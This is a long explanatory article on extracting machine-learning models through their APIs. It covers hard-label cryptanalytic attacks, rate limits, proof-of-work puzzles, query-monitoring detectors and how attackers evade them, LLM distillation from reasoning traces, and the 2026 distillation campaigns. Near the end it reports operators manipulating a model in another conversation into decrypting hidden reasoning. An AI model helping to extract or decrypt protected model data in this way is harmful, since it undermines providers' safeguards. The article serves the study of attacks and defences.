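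Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, base their attack on these bends. The small network from the section on exact scores shows the idea:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4)

Suppose the API hides the score and reports only whether it is low (below 6), medium (6 to 9) or high (above 9). The border between low and medium follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 where the first neuron is off and the line 7x₁ − 2x₂ = 5 where it is on, so it bends at (1, 1), where these lines meet. The border between medium and high likewise bends at (2, 3). Both bends lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, where the first neuron switches on or off. An attacker who locates both bends can therefore recover the neuron's weights, 2 and −1, and its bias, −1, up to a common factor.

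To find a bend, the attacker locates a boundary point by binary search, measures the tilt of the flat piece around it, and moves along that piece until the boundary changes direction. With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, measuring the tilt takes 783 more boundary points, or roughly 16,000 labels at 20 per point, and the attacker needs the tilt of both pieces that meet at a bend. The attacker must then work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and proceeds layer by layer as in the attacks on exact scores.

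The bends don't show on which side a neuron is active. Chen and colleagues published the first such attack using only labels in 2024. Their attack tried every combination of signs in a layer, so its computing time grew exponentially, although it needed only a polynomial number of queries. It worked only for two-class models and certain architectures, and the largest networks they recovered had four hidden neurons.

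Carlini and colleagues proposed a way to determine the signs in polynomial time. Starting at a bend, they move along the boundary in both directions permitted by the neuron's weights. The neuron usually affects later layers more on the side where it is on, so the next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner there. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Trying every combination of signs for one of its 256-neuron layers would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

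*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports that the experiments on trained models behind that result determined the signs with a white-box program. The program read the network's internal states and calculated the tilts of the boundary exactly, neither of which an API customer can do. Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

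### Does the method work on deep networks?

Ito and colleagues also disputed the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack assumes that the attacker can find enough bends for every neuron, but the number of queries needed to see some neurons switch grows exponentially with depth. Neurons that are always off do no harm, because they contribute nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on adds to the next layer's totals for every input, and without a bend the attacker can't recover its weights. Leaving out even one such neuron causes errors that can stop the attack.

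The solution is to recover the neuron's effect instead of its exact weights. While a ReLU neuron is on, it passes its total forward unchanged, so it acts as a linear function. The attacker can use bends from the next layer, which are easier to find, to work out what the neuron adds there. The copy then gives the right answers as long as the neuron stays on. This falls short of strict functional equivalence, but inputs where the difference matters are extremely rare.

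*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, by the same researchers, combines this technique with a new way to find signs. At each bend, the method compares the neuron's recovered weights with the tilts of the two flat pieces. Over many bends, the match varies more on the side where the neuron is on. The method reuses bends the attacker has already collected, so it normally needs no extra queries. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. This count excludes the first layer and the neurons that rarely switched.

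| Attack | Hidden neurons | How much of the attack used only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 4 | The signs came from trying every combination |
| Carlini and colleagues | 832 | Sign recovery on the trained network had white-box access |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | 64 or 96 | Every step, on trained networks |

The complete attack worked on networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes.

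Like most attacks that use exact scores, this attack assumes a fully connected ReLU network of known architecture, high-precision arithmetic and inputs that can take any real value. As in the linear case, even a perfect attack cannot recover the probabilities.

Computing time may become less of an obstacle. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method for grouping bends by neuron that speeds up the attack by several orders of magnitude. The method worked on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Faster grouping doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find the bends, so for a large commercial classifier, training a copy on labels remains the more realistic attack.

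### What honest customers lose

Tramèr and colleagues point out that an API that returns less information must still be useful to legitimate applications. Sorting holiday photographs may require only labels, but many other uses depend on probability scores.

Users who receive only the label can't choose their own threshold. Suppose a bank loses 20 times as much from a missed fraud as from a false alarm. It should investigate any payment with a fraud probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A two-class API that returns only the more likely label flags only payments above 50%, so the bank misses most of those it should investigate.

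If customers could set the threshold themselves, an attacker could recover the scores by sending the same payment with different thresholds and watching for the label to change. Seven queries are enough to find a payment's score to within a hundredth, and 20 to within a millionth. The same kind of search, with a logit bias in place of the threshold, recovers a language model's scores. A threshold that the provider sets once for each customer would reveal much less.

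Customers also use scores to decide when not to rely on the model. A clinic might accept an answer with a probability of 0.98 and send one with 0.55 to a doctor. The provider could preserve this option by returning "unsure" when no class reaches, say, 0.9. But for a logistic regression model, that extra answer lets an attacker work out the scale of the weights, which ordinary labels don't reveal. In the two-input example, with x₂ held at 0.5, the answer is "unsure" while x₁ is between about −1.10 and 1.10. The log-odds must rise from −2.20 to 2.20 over that distance, so the true weight of x₁ is 2. An attacker who knows the 0.9 threshold can find this weight with two binary searches, or about 40 labels.

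Returning only the label also prevents customers from recalibrating the model's output. A customer who receives probabilities can compare them with actual outcomes, correct them if the model is overconfident, and adjust them for local conditions. Suppose a diagnostic model learned from data in which 10% of patients had a disease, but only 1% of a clinic's patients have it. If the patients are otherwise similar, a reported probability of 0.70 should become about 0.18. This changes the correct label from "disease" to "healthy", but a clinic that sees only the original label can't make the correction.

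Auditing also becomes slower. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's recorded sex affects a credit model's decisions. Changing it lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.2. With exact scores, the auditor can detect this difference with one pair of queries. With labels, the auditor sees a change only for applicants whose log-odds are less than 0.2 above the approval boundary. If applicants' log-odds follow a normal distribution centered on the boundary with a standard deviation of 2, about 4% of applicants fall in that range. The auditor then needs about 25 pairs on average to see a single decision change, and many more to estimate the size of the effect.

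## Rate limits, prices and query monitoring

A provider can also make its model harder to copy without changing the answers, so honest customers still get full, accurate results. It can limit how many answers each customer receives, charge more for them, or watch for customers whose queries look like an attack. Most of these measures work only if the provider can tell which queries come from the same person.

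### How long a limit delays an attack

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make, or tokens it can use, in a given period, such as a minute or a day. The server counts each account's use and, once the account reaches the cap, refuses further requests until the period ends. A language-model API may cap both requests and tokens. If it allows 10,000 requests and 1 million tokens a day, a customer who wants 1,000-token answers will reach the token cap after at most 1,000 answers, well before the request cap.

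The time an attack takes is

T = Q / (L × A)

where Q is the number of queries it needs, L is the limit per account and A is the number of accounts. The table applies a limit of 10,000 queries a day to some of the attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for a digits model from its scores | 650 | 1.6 hours | 6 seconds |
| Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with generated images | 5,000 | 12 hours | 43 seconds |
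| Copying the digits model from labels | 65,000 | 6.5 days | 9 minutes |
| Knockoff Nets with ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| Solving for a ReLU network of 400,000 parameters | 4.8 million | 480 days | 12 hours |
| Data-free extraction of a CIFAR-10 classifier | 20 million | 2,000 days | 2 days |

These times assume that the server spreads the allowance evenly over the day. If a customer can use the whole allowance at once, the limit does not delay the first two attacks.

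A limit can therefore stop an attacker with one account from running attacks that need millions of queries. Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and the target would probably be obsolete by then. The limit does little against an attacker who has relevant images or a good image generator. To stretch the 5,000-query attack over 100 days, the provider would have to allow only 50 queries a day, which is too few for most commercial uses.

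*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models whose use requires the owner's authorization, includes a formula for the total number of answers an owner can safely give. To keep an attacker from making a copy with an error of ε or less, except with probability δ, the number of answers N must satisfy

N < c (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity and c is a constant. An owner who tolerates rough copies and wants to prevent only those with half the error can give four times as many answers. The formula assumes random queries and gives a number only if c is known. *OML* also proves that no such scheme gives perfect protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power and queries.

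Rate limits work better when each answer contains less information. Removing the scores from the digits model, for example, lengthens the attack from 1.6 hours to 6.5 days. For a language model with a width of 2,048, the attack to find the width takes 100 days with log-probabilities and more than four years without them. But using 100 accounts would cut the label-only attack on the digits model back to 1.6 hours. Removing scores also adds little protection when labels are almost as useful. One account could collect the 45,000 labels used for Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies in four and a half days.

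OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, recommends in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that providers set rate limits and user quotas, and restrict or obscure log-probabilities and logit bias. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends limiting the number and rate of each user's queries and reducing the detail in the outputs. Neither recommends a specific limit.

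### What the queries cost

The price of an attack is the number of queries multiplied by the price per query. At Google's minimum price in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, the 5,000-query attack would have cost $2.50, Knockoff Nets with 100,000 photographs $50, and the data-free attack $10,000.

Whether that is cheap depends on what the attacker would otherwise pay for labels. If Q queries at price p replace N labels written by people, copying saves money when a label costs more than

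p × Q / N

The data-free attack used 400 queries for each of the target's training images, so it was worthwhile only if a label cost more than 20 cents. Anyone can label pictures of horses and trucks, so paying people to do it would probably have been cheaper, and the resulting model would have been more accurate. Copying Atli and colleagues' bird classifier took about 17 queries per training image, so it saved money if a label cost more than 0.8 cents. Someone who can identify 200 bird species is likely to charge more than that per label.

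Raising prices is a crude defence because the largest honest customers pay the most. If Google had charged ten times as much, the 5,000-query attack would still have cost only $25, while a customer who needed a million predictions would have paid $5,000 instead of $500.

Language-model APIs usually charge by the token. At $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, plus the cost of the prompts. Paying people $5 per answer to write them would cost $500,000, so even a large increase in the API price would leave most of the saving intact.

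### Making suspicious customers do more work

A provider could instead charge more only for queries that seem likely to help an attacker. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, propose requiring computing time instead of money. The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before the API releases an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer looks for an ending to add to it. A hash function, which turns text into an unpredictable number, must turn the combined string into a number that starts with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

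The difficulty depends on how much information the customer has already taken. To estimate this, the provider trains many models on separate parts of its training data (50 or 250 in these experiments) and has them vote on each query. An answer on which nearly all of them agree reveals little about the data and adds little to the customer's total, while a split vote adds more. The provider then compares that total with what a typical customer would have reached after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the time needed for the puzzle is

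time = aˣ

With the value Dziedzic and colleagues chose for a, 1.0075, the time doubles for about every 93 units of difference.

| Data set | Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
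| CIFAR-10 | Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker with relevant images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

In these tests, the puzzles made Knockoff Nets take 170 to 290 times as long and added less than a quarter to an honest customer's time. But they added only 31 seconds to the attack in the last row, which produced the best CIFAR-10 copy. That attacker had images like the target's training data and used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. The defence mainly penalizes unfamiliar inputs, so an honest customer with unusual images could face long delays too.

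A 24-hour delay is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because renting an ordinary processor for a day costs little and an attacker can divide the puzzles among several machines. The customer's total also restarts from zero with each new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, so that splitting queries among accounts would save nothing, but they left this for future work.

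### Detecting unnatural queries

Model owners can monitor queries for signs of an attack. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that detection alone does not protect a model, because the owner still has to close the attacker's account or restrict what it receives.

PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), one of the best-known detectors, checks the distances between each customer's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between an ordinary customer's queries to do the same. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size produces many distances of about the same length, which show up as spikes in the curve.

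1. For each new image, it finds the distance to the most similar earlier image that the target put in the same class.
2. After collecting more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score near 1 if the rest follow a normal distribution.
3. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, it raises an alarm.

On MNIST, PRADA took 120 to 140 queries to detect two attacks that used altered images, with no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack based on Tramèr and colleagues' line searches. On traffic signs, it usually detected attacks with altered images after 430 to 550 queries, but at the lower thresholds it missed one of them completely. A higher threshold caught that attack but also caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that sent a series of pictures of the same sign.

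The alarms generally came soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones. By then the copy could already be quite good. One copy trained on only 100 real digits had an agreement score of 82.9% with the target.

Small false-alarm rates can also add up over many queries. Juuti and colleagues found that 0.6% of 50-query blocks raised a false alarm in one traffic-sign setting. At that rate, a customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks, would trigger about 0.7 false alarms on average.

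An attacker who knows how PRADA works can try to hide the pattern it detects among extra queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. On MNIST, a 1,600-query attack would grow to between about 6,400 and 15,900, which would still take less than two days at 10,000 queries a day.

Queries that use only real photographs may not look suspicious. *D-ADD* found that PRADA did not detect Knockoff Nets, an attack of this kind, and describes PRADA as also unsuitable for detecting attacks that generate their own queries. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far each query's features deviate from those expected for the target model. It also looks for similar deviations in different customers' queries, which could mean that the customers are working together.

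PRADA does no better on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that it raised alarms for 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers. They propose comparing a batch of 1,500 queries with past ordinary traffic instead. Software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

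MMD² = S(batch, batch) + S(past, past) − 2 S(batch, past)

S is the average similarity between queries in the two groups. The score is close to zero if the batch resembles past traffic and larger if it does not. The detector flags a batch whose score exceeds 95% of the scores from comparing ordinary batches with one another.

| Attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
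| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector needs large batches. In a smaller set of tests where 5% of the queries were attacks, it flagged 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. Choosing queries that resembled ordinary traffic also reduced detection, from 84% to 70% in one test, but the copy's agreement with the target fell from 78.3% to 70.1%.

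Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can mean many false alarms to investigate. Suppose one batch in 1,000 comes entirely from an attacker. Out of 100,000 batches, the detector would flag all 100 attacks and about 300 innocent batches, so three out of four alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice, because Liu and colleagues took most of their ordinary queries from data sets for a single task, such as film reviews, and a general chatbot's traffic is much more varied. Their detector also needs past traffic that is free of attacks. When 5% of that past traffic came from an attacker, the false-alarm rate rose above 60%.

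### Attacks spread over many accounts

Spreading an attack over more accounts shortens it and leaves less evidence in each account. In the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, each account sent several hundred queries a day, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example above. Providers try to link such accounts through payment, network and device records. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what providers can learn from the queries alone when those records don't link the accounts.

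Khilar added simulated campaigns to real chatbot conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of them. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with similar unusual topics did much better. That detector and two related ones found campaigns based on a standard set of mathematics problems in 86% to 100% of the weeks tested, with false alarms in about 2% of cases.

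Campaigns whose queries closely resembled those of real users mostly went undetected, but their answers were less useful for training. In a comparison using one small model and one mathematics test, training on these answers produced at most 42% of the gain from training on a detectable campaign's answers. Detection was also easier than it would be at a large provider, because the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those being monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector reliably found the campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

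Detecting an extraction campaign is difficult mainly because honest users also behave in groups. Students ask about the same homework, and a company may test a model from several accounts. In Khilar's tests, honest groups running the same mathematics benchmark set off one detector about as often as a real campaign did. If an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign in a fraction π of weeks, no detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With α at 1% and π at 5%, the limit is 20% of weeks.

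When a campaign differs only slightly from honest traffic, the provider can collect evidence over a longer period. Under ideal conditions, the average number of weeks needed is about

ln(1/α) / D

where D is the KL divergence between the detector's weekly scores with and without the campaign. If D is 0.5 and α is 1%, detection takes about nine weeks. The attacker keeps collecting answers during that time.

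Monitoring also affects customers' privacy because the provider may have to keep their queries. PRADA stored about 30 megabytes of images for each simulated traffic-sign customer who sent 6,000 queries, which would come to 30 terabytes for a million such customers. Proof of work needs only a running total for each customer. Khilar also warns that combining everyone's queries in one calculation can leak information. If an alarm about one customer depends partly on other customers' queries, anyone who can see the alarm's effects may learn something about those queries.

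### A theoretical limit on monitoring

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely if a common assumption in cryptography is correct. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studies defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model. Karchmer proves that, under this assumption, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can represent.

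The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they say whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but sometimes give the wrong answer. The task is to work out which positions they chose. The theorem needs a stronger version of the assumption, that even algorithms with somewhat less than exponential running time fail.

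If the assumption holds, an attacker can use covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The attacker designs queries that an efficient monitor cannot distinguish from honest ones, then uses secret information to learn the model from the answers. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or to adapt the queries to earlier answers.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee for this class of models but does not show that covert learning would be practical against a commercial classifier or language model. It also applies only to defences that classify customers by the pattern of their queries. A provider can still slow copying by limiting the number of answers or the information in each one.

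In some other cases, monitoring can guarantee that a model is safe from extraction, if it forces attackers to send the same kinds of queries as honest customers and nobody can efficiently learn the model from such queries. Many image classifiers do not seem to meet the second condition, since Oliynyk and colleagues made good copies using the labels that classifiers returned for ordinary, relevant photographs.

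## Copying a language model from its text alone

Many language-model services now return only text, which is in effect a long sequence of labels. The service usually samples these labels from the model's probabilities, so someone who trains another model on enough answers can recover some of the information in the missing scores. Most of American companies' 2026 accusations against Chinese laboratories concern this kind of copying.

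### Each token is a sampled label

Unlike a classifier's top label, a sampled token can change when an attacker repeats a query. Suppose that after a certain prompt the model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.28. An attacker can estimate this probability, p, by sending the prompt many times and counting the answers. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of repeats is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

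If a model gives a token a probability of 0.28, estimating that probability to within 0.03 at 95% confidence takes about 860 repeats of the same prompt. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. An API that reported log-probabilities could give that probability in one query. The 860 repeats also cover only one position in one answer, so nobody could copy a large model by counting sampled tokens.

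Training makes the counting unnecessary. The attacker collects prompts and answers, then adjusts the copy to minimize

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t in the target's answer, and q is the probability the copy gives that token given everything before it. Averaged over all the answers the target might have given, this loss is the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities and the copy's, which an attacker with full probability vectors would also minimize. Each sampled token gives a noisy update that is right only on average, but much of the noise cancels over a large training set because similar passages appear in many answers and the copy uses the same weights for all of them.

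The copy learns the probabilities that the service samples from, which may differ from the model's own. If the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 and the service samples at a temperature of 0.5, it will pick them with probabilities of about 0.86, 0.14 and 0.001. The attacker then needs far more text to learn anything about the third token. This hardly matters to someone who wants a capable model and doesn't care about matching the target's probabilities, and text with fewer unlikely tokens may even be better training data.

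The copy learns most from the tokens in an answer that it would have given a low probability. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the copy would have given 950 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 50 a probability of 0.1. A token that the copy gives probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information for it, so the whole answer carries about 180 bits, of which 166 come from the 50 unlikely tokens. The attacker starts with a pretrained model that can already write grammatically and reproduce many facts, so the training only has to supply what is missing.

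One weakness of training on text is that the copy learns to continue text the target wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an error at one token in 1,000, only about 37% of its 1,000-token answers will be error-free, and after each error it is continuing a passage unlike those it trained on.

### Style without knowledge

In the first widely read test of this method, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on standard tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The copies had learned ChatGPT's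 confident, well-organized style but not its accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice that they were less accurate.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could close the gap only with an unwieldy amount of data or a better starting model. Both have since become easier to get. Open models are far stronger than those of 2023, and the campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 involved millions of exchanges. Gudibande and colleagues also collected answers from models that replied more or less directly, whereas newer models write out their reasoning first.

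### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A reasoning trace is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. If the question is how many pens there are in 17 boxes of 24, the answer, 408, is only a token or two long. The trace might show that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that these add up to 408. A copy trained only on answers has to learn the multiplication as a single step. A copy trained on traces as well can learn three easier steps and write them out when solving new problems.

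Traces also record what a polished answer leaves out, such as abandoned attempts and how the model found its own mistakes. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls traces a prime target for this reason. Anthropic called them "the most valuable kind of data" for training a copy, in a post reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. When the correct answers are known, as they are for many mathematics and programming problems, the attacker can also discard traces that lead to wrong answers.

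A result from early 2025 suggests how much a model can learn from another model's reasoning traces. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected traces from one of Google's Gemini models for 1,000 questions and fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The competition has only 30 questions, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers.

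DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes distillation with permission, since DeepSeek owned the target model. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of which contained reasoning, and this student scored 72.6% on the same competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced on problems and was rewarded for correct answers. That model scored 47.0%, so imitating a stronger model worked much better than practice alone.

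Neither experiment compared traces with ordinary answers from the same target, so they don't show how much a provider would gain by hiding the traces. OpenAI made that comparison in an internal study it described in November 2026. It trained two copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's had what a customer normally sees: the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools such as a code runner.

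According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favorably for reasoning traces, saying that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning with more computation per question. A student that has learned to reason at length may do badly when it has to stop early.

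OpenAI takes the results as support for protecting its models' reasoning, but they support this only partly, because a student model trained on ordinary visible output could match or beat one trained on the reasoning under some conditions. The study also covered only one group of skills and came from a company with an interest in the answer.

A customer who can't see a model's reasoning traces can still ask it to explain an answer. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such an explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it still gives a student model intermediate steps to learn from.

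A language model can also grade answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and that distillers also collect tasks for reinforcement learning. The student then writes its own answers and learns from the scores, without seeing the target's solution. Each score is a single label, but it applies to text the student wrote, so the student doesn't train only on another model's text.

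### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. An account allowed 10,000 queries a day could send that many in a morning, so an ordinary per-account limit may not catch such a campaign. The number per account varied widely, though. Anthropic said that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out to an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each. It also said that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

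Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had named the right companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This would be strong evidence, but the post only describes it, so outsiders cannot check it.

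Other American accusations were similar. Google said a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Computer Weekly reported. A White House memo then alleged coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts, according to ASIS International.

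The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September. Their advisory says that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure omits the cost of the distilled data.

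Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged distillation period.

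The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek kept updating both. That would explain most of the list, but not the three models that appeared after mid-2025. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem, because it names Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. Other entries fit the release dates, such as the claim that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2. The errors make the lists weak evidence about which model helped to train which, though they don't show that the companies are innocent.

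OpenAI's own report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It also reports related activity by more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI said it had stopped by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether all of it came from a single source.

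The number of requests doesn't measure how much reasoning the operators obtained. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI also didn't say which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add any "for security reasons".

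Tom's Hardware also describes a report that Anthropic published earlier in September. Anthropic said that in one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If so, the queries were real users' ordinary questions, and a detector that looks for unnatural queries would have flagged few of them.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
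|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Claude, ten days, reported in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

### Replies and doubts

The companies and the Chinese government dispute at least part of this account. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September as having no basis in fact or law.

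Other critics accept that the queries happened but doubt that they mattered much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. It treats Moonshot and MiniMax differently because they used Claude much more broadly.

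The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the distilled data helped. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to improve a model's mathematics considerably, so 150,000 exchanges could matter if DeepSeek chose them well. But a small open model has much more to learn from a better model than a leading laboratory's flagship does. Nobody outside these companies can separate the effect of the distilled data from the effects of the companies' own research, computing power and other training data.

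The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's later example. Anthropic said that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had distilled Claude while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government center judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The center judged the finished model, so its assessment doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from Claude.

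Some critics also consider the complaints hypocritical. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the laboratories trained their own models on enormous collections of text whose authors and publishers sometimes objected. It cites the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had used. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't affect whether copying through an API works.

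### Hiding the reasoning

Most providers of reasoning models no longer show customers the full trace, though they may show a summary. The model still needs its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues, so the provider can encrypt the trace and send it to the customer's program, which can't read it but returns it with the next message. Tom's Hardware explains that the provider then doesn't have to store the trace.

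In July, the operators that OpenAI reported got a model in another conversation to decrypt the reasoning and reproduce it as readable text, without breaking the encryption themselves. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper summarized by Tom's Hardware, describes a related weakness that researchers had found at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the researchers reported it and the providers responded, the same attacks stopped working.

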